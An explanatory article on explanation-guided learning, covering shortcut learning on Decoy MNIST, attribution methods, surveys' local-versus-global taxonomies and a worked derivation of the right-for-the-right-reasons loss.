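# Global and Local Guidance of Model Explanations with Human Prior Knowledge

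## What does it mean to train a model through its explanations?

Explanation-guided learning is a family of methods for training machine-learning models on human knowledge about which evidence should count, as well as on the right answers. An ordinary image classifier learns only from pictures and their labels. In explanation-guided learning, developers also compute an explanation of what the classifier's output depends on during training, and penalise the classifier where this explanation disagrees with the human knowledge. The guidance can be local, applying to the explanation of each single prediction, or global, applying to one description of the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Most of the work so far concerns images and text, and papers in the field also use names such as explanation supervision, attention supervision and learning from explanations.

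### The Decoy MNIST problem

MNIST is a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) turned it into Decoy MNIST by placing a 4 × 4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the square's shade depends on the digit $y$ and equals $255 - 25y$, so a 0 gets a white square (255), a 3 a light grey one (180) and a 9 a nearly black one (30). In the test images, the shade is random. A small neural network scored 96% on the test images of plain MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, it scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images.

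Later papers reuse the name "Decoy MNIST" for different images, so accuracy figures for it are not always comparable. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in each corner, while *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) puts a label-revealing colour patch beside the digit and randomly swaps the two.

A model is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, that turns an input such as an image into a probability for each possible label. The loss is a number that measures how far those probabilities are from the correct labels. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and adjusts each one slightly to lower the loss. A function that reads the strokes of the digit and one that reads only the shade of the square can both name every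 training digit correctly, so both can bring the loss close to zero. Nothing in the loss favours the first, which is why the labels could not prevent the failure. Checking the model on held-back training images would not expose the problem, because those images have the same squares.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler example. Its training images show either a star, always in the top right or bottom left, or a moon, always in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the classes: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) and the location. People classify the images by shape, but a standard fully connected network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the class. Test scores can't show which of these rules a model uses if the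 test images follow the same pattern as the training images.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formalizes this idea by picking out the subset of input features that is relevant to solving the task as intended. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside that subset is spurious, however strong, and a model takes a shortcut when it relies on such a correlation. Which correlations count as spurious therefore depends on who picks the subset. The paper's running example is a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds, trained on photographs that mostly show the birds in their usual surroundings. The water behind a bird is spurious if the classifier is meant to judge the bird, but relevant if it is meant to judge by habitat, in which case the bird's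 own features are spurious. The images and labels could be identical in both cases, so a person has to state which features ought to count. Explanation-guided learning is a way of getting that statement into training.

Models that could use either kind of feature often learn the shortcut. It may be easier to learn or less noisy, as a flat grey patch is less noisy than handwriting. The shortcut does not have to be perfectly linked to the label. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) added coloured patches, backgrounds and colour casts to pictures of clothing, with links to the label ranging in strength from 50% to 95%. The stronger the link, the better an unguided network scored on test images that kept it, and the worse it scored on images where the cue was random. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several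 hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

### Explainers and attributions

Most guidance methods act on an attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature, giving that feature's contribution to the prediction. For an image, the features are pixels and the attribution looks like a heat map. The procedure that computes the attribution is called the explainer.

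The simplest explainer is the input gradient, which is the derivative of the model's output with respect to the pixels, with the parameters held fixed. Training instead uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies the method by noting that, near any given image, the score for a class is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels. The size of each weight shows how much a small change to that pixel would change the score. One backward pass computes the whole map of weights. Ross and colleagues applied the method to a Decoy MNIST image of a 7 that their network misclassified as a 3, and the map highlighted the square in the corner.

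Because an input gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, it can miss features that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1 the output climbs from 0 to 1, and beyond that it stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although the output depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

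$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, exactly how much the output changed. The attributions always add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Computing them takes 20 to 300 passes through the network instead of one.

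Grad-CAM explains a prediction using a convolutional network's feature maps. The network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where its pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the maps of the last convolutional layer and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell. It averages the gradients within each map to get that map's weight, sums the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. For the networks studied in the paper, the resulting grid was as coarse as 14 × 14, which is enough to locate a region of the image but not individual pixels.

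The choice of explainer also limits the choice of model. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, note that input gradients require a differentiable model and Grad-CAM requires a convolutional network. LIME, another common explainer, works with any model. It perturbs one input many times, records how the prediction changes and fits a small linear model to the results.

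### What an explanation covers, and whether it is true

All of these procedures give local explanations, each of which concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance as an average of the attributions over a dataset or as a short decision tree that approximates the model. The two can look quite different on Decoy MNIST, where a local attribution for the misled network would concentrate on the corner containing that image's square, while the average over the dataset would spread across all four corners. Ross and colleagues chose to work locally partly for this kind of reason. A single importance value per feature assumes that the feature matters equally everywhere, but in a nonlinear model many features matter only for particular examples.

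An explanation can be good in two largely unrelated senses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. In explanation-guided learning, researchers usually measure plausibility as agreement with what a person marked as relevant. If a network classifies digits using only the grey square in the corner of an image, a heat map concentrated on that corner is faithful but implausible. A heat map that covers the strokes of the digit is plausible, but it misrepresents how the network made its prediction.

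Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that learns from human-written explanations to produce a text justifying each prediction. Such a system will tend to produce convincing texts, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the model reached its output. They also argue that people should not judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. A human annotation can therefore serve as a training target, but agreement with it is evidence only of plausibility.

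Papers use different terms for these properties. Dembinsky and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity". *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), the main survey of the field, calls plausibility "alignment" and is not entirely consistent about the boundary between plausibility and faithfulness. It illustrates faithfulness with a medical model whose explanations fit the diagnostic reasoning of human experts, which is plausibility on Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

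### The training objective

Gao and colleagues sum up the approach in one formula. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

$$L_{\text{Pred}}\big(f(X), Y\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{Exp}}\big(g(f, \langle X, Y\rangle), \hat{M}\big) + \beta\, \Omega\big(g(f, \langle X, Y\rangle)\big)$$

Here $X$ stands for the inputs, $Y$ for their labels and $g$ for the explainer, which takes the model and the data and returns an explanation.

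The first term is the ordinary task loss. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, it is the only term left, and training on Decoy MNIST produces the network that fails at test time.

The second term, explanation supervision, measures how far the explanation is from a target $\hat{M}$ that a person has supplied. Ross and colleagues, for example, mark the grey square as irrelevant and penalise large input gradients inside it. A function that depends on the shade of the square is now penalised even when it predicts every label correctly, so the two rules no longer have the same loss. The comparison is rarely exact, because explainers return continuous values and people mostly draw binary masks.

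The third term, explanation regularisation, uses a function $\Omega$ to penalise explanations that lack some general property, for instance those that spread importance over too many features. It needs no target explanation. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the explanation terms count relative to the task term. They are hard to choose when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, because a model that relies on it will also score well on validation. Ross and colleagues suggest raising the weight until the task term and the explanation term are roughly equal in size.

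The formula assumes, as Ross and colleagues state openly, that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, forcing them to match domain knowledge should also bring the model's behaviour into line with that knowledge. If the explanations are not faithful, training can lower the second term by changing the heat map without changing the model's dependence on the shortcut.

The explainer must also usually be differentiable with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$, so that training can work out which small change to $\theta$ would improve the explanation. Training adjusts $\theta$ by differentiating the whole objective, and the second and third terms depend on $\theta$ only through the explanation. For input gradients, this means differentiating twice, first with respect to the pixels and then with respect to $\theta$. LIME's cycle of sampling and fitting has no convenient derivative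 with respect to $\theta$, and it is slow. In rough laptop timings by Ross and colleagues, one explanation on Decoy MNIST took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with input gradients. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 training images once would take more than 25 hours with LIME and under three seconds with input gradients.

Friedrich and colleagues describe methods that turn a user's feedback into additional training examples instead of a term in the loss. Training then doesn't have to differentiate through the explainer, so these methods work with any explainer, including LIME.

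### Forms of prior knowledge

The most common form of human knowledge in this literature is a rationale mask on one example. A radiologist who diagnoses cancer from a CT scan can outline the suspicious lesion, and the outline becomes the target $\hat{M}$ for that scan. A mask may also mark what is irrelevant, such as the 16 pixels of the square in a Decoy MNIST image. Friedrich and colleagues think the irrelevant parts are often easier to identify, and caution that rewarding a model for attending to the right region does not by itself stop it from using the wrong one.

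People can also assign each feature a single importance value for the whole dataset. Gao and colleagues cite a toxic comment classifier whose developers specified a target attribution for each word in the vocabulary, with high values for toxic words, so nobody had to annotate individual comments.

A rule is a third possibility. Ross and colleagues cite a model for pneumonia patients that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk, because the asthma patients in the training data had received better care. A clinician who saw this as an explicit rule, "asthma lowers the risk", could delete it. Several tools in Gao and colleagues' survey let users edit rules this way, either in the model itself or in a simpler model that approximates it.

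Some prior knowledge applies to features in general rather than to particular ones. A developer may believe only that an image classifier should give neighbouring pixels similar importance (smoothness), or that a model with thousands of inputs should rely on few of them (sparsity). The developer can encode these preferences in $\Omega$ without annotations.

Finally, a person may want to give an instruction about a concept, a property with a human name such as colour or shape. Friedrich and colleagues give the example "Never base the decision on the shape of object X". A pixel mask cannot express this because an object's shape and colour occupy the same part of the image.

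## What separates global from local guidance, and how do surveys classify the methods?

Local guidance corrects the explanation of a single input, as when a radiologist outlines a lesion on one CT scan. Global guidance applies to the model's behavior across all inputs, as when a clinician rejects the rule "asthma lowers the risk" for every patient. Gao and colleagues classify explanation-guided learning methods roughly this way, first by whether the guidance is local or global and then by how it enters training.

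### Gao and colleagues' taxonomy

| Level | Class | Subtypes | What guides training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Explanation supervision | Aggregated attributions | One target for the average attribution over the dataset |
| Global | Explanation supervision | Surrogate | A person's corrections to a simple model, usually a set of rules, that imitates the complex one |
| Global | Explanation regularisation | None | A general preference about the global explanation, such as reliance on few features |
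| Local | Explanation supervision | Images; text; other features | A separate target for each example |
| Local | Explanation regularisation | General properties; distillation | A general preference about every explanation, or the explanations of another trained model |
| Local | Data augmentation | Amplifying relevant parts; masking them | New training examples built from explanations |

A developer can supervise aggregated attributions by computing an attribution for every example, averaging them and comparing the average with a single target. This works with any differentiable local explainer, and people supply one set of importance values instead of one per example. The toxic comment classifier with a target attribution for each word in its vocabulary is an example. Gao and colleagues warn that averaging over an unrepresentative sample distorts the explanation that training is supposed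 to correct.

Supervision through a surrogate is a looser class. In one of the systems that Gao and colleagues list, user-edited rules replace the original model. In another, the user's corrections lead to retraining, and in a third, the edits adjust the model's predictions without retraining. Only the system that retrains is closely related to the training objective they treat as central to the field, because the other two leave the original model's parameters unchanged.

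A common form of global regularisation penalises the weights connecting the input features to the rest of the network, so that the network no longer uses many of those features. Another favours networks that small decision trees can approximate well, with a separate tree for each of several predefined regions of the input space.

Most methods use local supervision. Gao and colleagues say it is popular because experts can easily explain a single case and because explainers such as Grad-CAM work on large networks. Its drawback is that every example needs an annotation.

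Local regularisation covers both general preferences, such as smooth or sparse heat maps, and distillation, in which the explanations of a trained model guide a new one. Distillation fits awkwardly in this class because its loss compares each explanation with a specific target, as supervision does, although the target comes from a model. Gao and colleagues warn that the new model can inherit the old one's faults. For example, if the old model's heat maps emphasise the background, the new model learns to emphasise it too.

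Data augmentation usually leaves the loss alone, and ordinary training on the new examples does the rest.

### One penalty per example, or one on the average

Let $a_i$ be the attribution that the explainer returns for example $i$, and let $\ell$ measure the distance between an attribution and its target. Local supervision has a target $m_i$ for each of the $N$ examples, while global supervision by aggregation has one target $m$ for the dataset:

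$$L_{\text{local}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(a_i,\, m_i\big) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{global}} = \ell\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i,\; m\Big)$$

The local loss penalises each attribution and then adds up the penalties, whereas the global loss averages the attributions first and then penalises the average. The order matters because positive and negative attributions can cancel when averaged.

Suppose a developer believes that a feature $x_2$ should play no part in the predictions. The target for $x_2$ is then zero everywhere, and the penalty can simply be the square of its attribution. Suppose also that the explainer is the input gradient and that the model has learned

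$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$$

on data where $x_1$ is $+1$ in half of the examples and $-1$ in the other half. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_2$ is $2x_1$, so the attribution of $x_2$ is $+2$ in half of the examples and $-2$ in the rest. Its average is 0, and so is the global loss. The local loss, divided by $N$ to make the two comparable, is 4.

The model does depend on $x_2$. When $x_1 = 1$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 moves the output from 1 to 3, and when $x_1 = -1$ the same change moves it from $-1$ to $-3$. The global loss does not detect this dependence because raising $x_2$ increases the output as often as it decreases it.

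Longer training with the global loss would not help. If we replace the 2 in the formula with an adjustable weight $w$, the attribution of $x_2$ becomes $wx_1$, which averages to zero for any $w$. The global loss is therefore flat in $w$, so its gradient does not change $w$. The local loss per example is $w^2$, which has a slope of 4 at $w = 2$, so each training step moves $w$ towards zero.

A developer who wants a single number for the dataset can avoid the cancellation by averaging absolute values, which gives 2 in this example. The table compares the three penalties on this model and on a linear one.

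| Penalty on the attributions $a_i$ of $x_2$ | $f = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ | $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the signed average, $\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i\big)^2$ | 0 | 4 |
| Average of the squares, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i^2$ | 4 | 4 |
| Average of the absolute values, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lvert a_i \rvert$ | 2 | 2 |

In the linear model, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 2 for every example, so the derivatives can't cancel when averaged. In any linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, the input gradient for feature $j$ is $w_j$ everywhere, so the global loss is $w_j^2$ and the local loss is $Nw_j^2$. These differ only by the factor $N$, which the weight $\alpha$ on the explanation term can absorb. With input gradients, the choice between a local and a global penalty therefore matters only if the model is nonlinear.

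With other explainers, attributions can again cancel out, even in a linear model. Integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the feature's difference from the baseline. If $x_2$ is $+1$ and $-1$ equally often and the baseline is 0, its attributions in $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ are $+2$ and $-2$, which average to zero.

The gap between the two losses has an exact size when the penalty is a square and every example has the same target $m$:

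$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - m)^2 = (\bar{a} - m)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - \bar{a})^2$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average attribution. The left side is the local loss per example, the first term on the right is the global loss, and the second is the variance of the attribution across the dataset. A local penalty with a shared target therefore pushes the average attribution toward the target and also pushes the attribution toward the same value in every example.

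If the target is zero, the second demand is what the developer wants, since a feature that should not count should not count anywhere. It is less desirable with other targets. Suppose the target is 1 and a word has an attribution of 2 in half of the texts and 0 in the other half. The global loss is zero, but the local loss is 1 for each text, although the word may well matter in some sentences and not in others. Ross and colleagues raised this objection to using a single importance value per feature. A penalty on the average avoids part of the problem because the model can still learn where the feature matters.

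However, absolute values discard the direction of the effect. The developers of the toxic comment classifier wanted certain words to count towards the label "toxic", but an average of absolute values would be just as high if those words counted against it.

The signed average also changes with the mix of examples, as Gao and colleagues' warning about sampling suggests. If $x_1$ is $+1$ in three quarters of the examples instead of half, the average attribution of $x_2$ in $f = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ rises from 0 to 1, although the model is the same. Training usually works through the data in small random batches, and a developer may compute the average within each batch, so that it varies with the batch's mix of examples. In the original example, the expected square of the average over $B$ independently drawn examples is $4/B$, which is 4 for a single example, 0.4 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. A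 penalty defined as global can thus behave partly like a local one when the batches are small.

### Is the explanation global, or the person's statement?

People call a method global either because it constrains one explanation of the whole model or because it uses a statement that a person intends for the whole dataset. Gao and colleagues classify methods by the explanation, but many methods are global in one sense and local in the other.

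Suppose a bank tells its developers that a loan model must ignore race. This instruction is global because it covers every applicant, but the developers can enforce it locally by penalising the attribution to race in each applicant's explanation. They don't need to annotate individual applicants, because race is in the same column of every row. A local penalty is also safer than one on the signed average. If $x_1$ in the worked example stands for one of two kinds of job and $x_2$ for race, the model favours one group in the first kind of job and the other group in the second. These effects cancel in the signed average, so a penalty on it would not correct the model.

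A method by Weinberger and colleagues has the same structure but uses nonzero targets. It compares each example's local attributions with importance values that hold for the whole dataset.

In their taxonomy, Gao and colleagues list work by Erion and colleagues on priors about attributions under both global supervision, as a method that produces one pixel-level map for the model, and local regularisation, as a penalty that makes explanations smooth. The two senses of "global" explain at least part of this double listing. The prior that neighbouring pixels should have similar importance is about images in general, but a developer can apply the penalty to each image's heat map separately.

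A general statement is easier to turn into a constraint when each feature means the same thing in every example, as a column in a table does and a word in a vocabulary mostly does. On Decoy MNIST, a developer could use one fixed mask over the four corners, 64 of the 784 pixels, because the grey squares appear only there and the handwritten digits rarely extend that far. The metal token that identified the hospital in the pneumonia X-rays is harder to handle. If its position varies from scan to scan, no fixed set of pixels can express the general statement "ignore the token", and a person or a program has to find the token in each image.

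The reverse combination, a global explanation with local feedback, also exists. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework by Popordanoska and colleagues that shows the user a set of rules summarising the whole model. The user corrects individual examples, and the model is retrained on the corrected data. Training does not constrain the explanations, because the rules serve only to help the user find mistakes. Both Teso and colleagues and Gao and colleagues classify the framework as a global method.

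Other methods have ended up in different classes in different surveys. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, cover 15 studies in which people correct text models after seeing explanations, and five of these also appear in Teso and colleagues' table. Both surveys class two of the five as local, and the other three are harder to place:

- REMOTE is local for Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni and global for Teso and colleagues. People examine cases in which a model fails and write down how they would reason about them. One such statement concerns the word "dumb" directly before a hateful word, and asks for higher attributions for both words and for their interaction. It can apply to any text with that pattern. Neither survey gives its reasons, but a local explanation combined with a general statement would account for both labels.
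- EluciDebug sorts emails with a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple model with a separate weight for each word. It shows users how much each word counted and lets them change the weights. Teso and colleagues class it as local, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni as both local and global. The second label makes sense for so simple a model, since a word has the same weight in every email and a change prompted by one email affects all the others that contain the word.
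- FIND shows a word cloud for each internal feature of a text classifier, made from the words across the training set that best characterise that feature, and users can switch features off. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call it global. So does Teso and colleagues' table, although their text discusses FIND among the local methods, as a system built on sets of local explanations.

A global explanation built from local ones, as in FIND, is hard to classify as either global or local. Other explanations cover more than one prediction but less than the whole model. Teso and colleagues call an explanation regional if it holds throughout a well-defined region around an input, as a path through a decision tree does. By that definition, the penalty that fits a separate tree to each region is regional, although Gao and colleagues count it as global. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest explaining groups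 of predictions, such as all the false positives of one class, but they found no study that used such explanations to correct a text model.

Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni review, ten show people only local explanations, two only global ones and three both. They think global explanations may be less common because a global explanation of a complex model is either too coarse to reveal much or too detailed to understand. Their example is FIND, which worked better on obvious faults, such as gender bias in a detector of abusive language, than on subtle ones, such as the shift from reviews of one type of product to another. The drawback of local explanations is that somebody has to inspect them one by one.

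A handful of local explanations can be enough to correct a model globally. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recount an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers LIME explanations for ten predictions of a newsgroup classifier. The workers picked out words that should not have influenced the predictions, and the researchers deleted these words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They repeated the whole process for three rounds, and the classifier generalised better after each one.

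### Other ways of sorting the methods

Gao and colleagues' taxonomy starts from the explanation and the loss, and leaves open how a person comes to see the explanation in the first place. The typology by Friedrich and colleagues fills this gap for explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations while it is still learning. It describes each method as a loop with four steps:

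1. Select: choose examples for a person to look at, at random or by some strategy, such as picking those on which the model is least certain.
2. Explain: compute the model's prediction for each one, along with an explanation.
3. Obtain: collect the person's corrections to both, and convert them into a form that training can use.
4. Revise: retrain the model with the corrections, through the loss or through additional data.

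The steps show how similar the existing methods are. Friedrich and colleagues compare six that, in their set-up, all select examples at random and take a mask as feedback. The methods differ only in the explainer and the revision. Four penalise the model for relying on what the person marked as irrelevant, one rewards it for relying on what the person marked as relevant, and one adds examples to the dataset. All six use local explanations, so the choice of examples matters a good deal because it determines which faults a person can notice. A single global explanation covers the whole model, so the person doesn't need to choose examples.

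Teso and colleagues also study interaction, but sort the methods by goal, type of explanation, type of feedback and how training uses the feedback. The goal may be to learn a new model, to debug a faulty one or to edit a model whose workings an expert can inspect. They find that methods for learning tend to use local explanations, methods for editing use rules, and methods for debugging use both.

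Their types of explanation include example attribution, which has no separate class in Gao and colleagues' taxonomy. An example attribution identifies the training examples that contributed most to a prediction, instead of scoring the features of the input. If a network mistakes a husky for a wolf because someone labelled a similar husky "wolf" in the training data, a heat map would be of little use, but a list of influential examples would reveal the mislabelled image.

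Another of their cases, FROTE, lets users edit rules that describe the model's behaviour, then generates artificial training examples that agree with the edited rules. This is data augmentation guided by global statements. The taxonomy has no category for it, because Gao and colleagues include augmentation only under local guidance.

The format of an explanation does not determine how much of the model it covers. Teso and colleagues treat rules as the typical global explanation and attributions as local, which works as a rule of thumb. But their survey includes LORE, which produces rules for a single prediction, and Gao and colleagues' aggregated attributions are global.

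Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni record each study's method, along with its task, its model, the source of the fault and who gave the feedback. Four of their 15 studies used simulated feedback instead of people. In one, an automatic procedure had marked 20% of the input words as relevant, and these words were used in place of a person's answers. Simulation is quick and cheap, but it leaves out the mistakes, interruptions and frustration of real annotators. A taxonomy based on losses would put a simulated study and one with real users in the same class.

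For text, the kind of explanation a person gives also matters. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) distinguishes highlights, which mark words in the input, from free text. Its example comes from a dataset in which a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The first sentence mentions a blond child, and the second says the child has brown hair. A highlight marks "blond" and "brown", and a free-text explanation adds that a blond child would not have brown hair. Researchers expect free text to suit tasks that need more reasoning because highlights show only which parts of the input matter, not the knowledge that makes them matter.

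Most methods that use highlights add an explanation term to the loss. Methods that use free text most commonly have a program translate the explanation into a logical test, which returns 1 if the explanation applies to a text and 0 otherwise. The developer runs the test on unlabelled texts and gives a provisional label to those that pass. An explanation written about one example thus becomes a rule for the whole dataset, which is another case of a local statement with a global effect.

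Hartmann and Sonntag describe two more methods that work with either kind of explanation. In multi-task learning, two models share most of their parameters, and one learns to predict the label while the other learns to reproduce the human explanation. In explain-and-predict methods, one component produces an explanation from the input and another predicts the label from that explanation alone. Multi-task learning doesn't have this constraint, so the label model can make its prediction without using the explanation model's output.

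A different way to sort methods is by the part of the training process that they change. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, attribute this scheme to Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Explaining*, and name the data, the loss, the gradient and the model among its categories. *IMPACTX* (2025) gives a similar list of four:

- Data: explanations help to generate artificial examples or to change the distribution of the existing ones.
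- Intermediate features: explanations determine which of the values computed inside the network to scale, mask or transform.
- Loss: an additional term depends on the explanation.
- Gradient: the importance of the features changes the parameter updates directly, while the loss stays the same.

Both penalties in the worked example fall under "loss", so this scheme does not distinguish local from global guidance. But it covers methods that Gao and colleagues' formula leaves out, such as FIND, where a user's switching off an internal feature changes the network's intermediate features without adding an explanation term to the loss.

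The scheme also includes methods that use no human knowledge. *IMPACTX* itself presents a fully automated method in which explanations help to train a model without a person specifying what should matter. Gupta and Narayanan separate methods that aim to make models easier to interpret from those that aim to make them generalise better. They find that most existing work pursues the first aim, which a method can achieve without making the model's predictions more accurate.

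## How do losses on single explanations work?

Most local explanation supervision derives from the input-gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues tried on Decoy MNIST. They call the loss "right for the right reasons" (shortened to RRR in later papers). Later methods use a different explainer, reward relevant evidence instead of penalising irrelevant evidence, or allow for mistakes in the mask.

### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

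Take $N$ examples with $D$ features each, and a mask $M$ in which $M_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ of example $n$ should not count and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the input gradient by the mask leaves only the entries that ought to be zero. Squaring them treats positive and negative slopes alike, and adding them up gives a single penalty:

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(M_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

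Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model assigns to label $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, and the last is a standard penalty on large parameters. An example without a mask adds nothing to the middle term, so developers can mix annotated and unannotated examples.

Ross and colleagues also considered the opposite approach, requiring large gradients in the relevant regions. They decided against it for two reasons. Many good models should have small gradients even for relevant features when an input is far from the decision boundary. Also, nobody knows in advance how large the gradients for relevant features should be, whereas the target for irrelevant features is zero.

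They differentiate the logarithms of the probabilities because this worked best in practice. An example with two labels suggests why. Let $x_1$ summarise the strokes of a digit and $x_2$ the shade of the square, and suppose the model computes the probability of the first label as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The gradient of $p$ with respect to the shade is $w_2\,p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.99$ this is only $0.0099\,w_2$, so a model that was confident because of the shade would receive almost no penalty. The gradient of the sum of the two log-probabilities is $w_2(1-2p)$, or $-0.98\,w_2$ at the same point.

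However, this second gradient is zero at $p = 0.5$ for any $w_2$, so a model can also avoid the penalty by predicting $p = 0.5$ for every input.

### One training step

A training step with this loss has two backward passes instead of one:

1. The network computes its probabilities for a batch of examples.
2. A first backward pass computes the gradient $g_{nd}$ of the summed log-probabilities with respect to every input feature. The software records this calculation so that it can differentiate it later.
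3. The program multiplies each $g_{nd}$ by the mask, squares and adds the results, and combines them with the other terms.
4. A second backward pass computes the slope of the total with respect to every parameter.
5. Each parameter moves a small distance against its slope.

The second derivative enters at step 4. By the chain rule, the slope of one squared entry with respect to a parameter $\theta_j$ is

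$$2\,M_{nd}^2\; g_{nd}\;\frac{\partial g_{nd}}{\partial \theta_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial g_{nd}}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}$$

The mixed derivative on the right measures how a change in the parameter would alter the explanation.

Suppose the two-label model has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, so that it depends more on the shade than on the strokes, and sees an example of the first label with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.953, and the cross-entropy is 0.049. The gradient for the shade is $2(1 - 2 \times 0.953) = -1.81$, and its square is 3.28. A weight of $\lambda_1 = 0.014$ brings the penalty to 0.046, close to the cross-entropy. Leaving out the $\lambda_2$ term, a step of size 1 has the following effect:

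| | Stroke weight $w_1$ | Shade weight $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the step | 1 | 2 |
| Slope of the cross-entropy | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| Slope of the weighted penalty | +0.009 | +0.055 |
| Total slope | −0.038 | +0.008 |
| Value after the step | 1.038 | 1.992 |

Cross-entropy alone would have raised both weights by 0.047, since both features predict the label. With the penalty, the stroke weight $w_1$ still rises and the shade weight falls. Although nobody marked the strokes as irrelevant, the penalty also slows the growth of $w_1$, because a less confident prediction has a smaller log-probability gradient.

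In most of their experiments, Ross and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000 to balance the two terms. Changing this weight by a factor of ten hardly affected accuracy. With a much larger weight, the cross-entropy became negligible and the model did no better than random guessing, as expected from the escape route at $p = 0.5$.

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On Decoy MNIST, masks over the grey squares restored the network's test accuracy to the level it reaches on plain MNIST.

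A second dataset, Iris-Cancer, joined four measurements of iris flowers to the features of breast cancer samples, giving 100 examples with 34 features. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test data but 81% after the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test set. When they penalised those four features during training, accuracy was almost the same with and without the flower measurements.

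The third was a set of artificial 5 × 5 colour images that either of two rules could classify equally well. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Unguided networks learned the corner rule every time, and a penalty on the corners made them learn the other rule. Switching rules required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but for only 50 when every training batch included some annotated images. At intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

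Masks can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. On the colour images, a network penalised for using anything except the corners reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, while an unguided one needed almost 10,000. Penalising the corners had the opposite effect on small training sets, probably because the top-middle rule is harder to learn.

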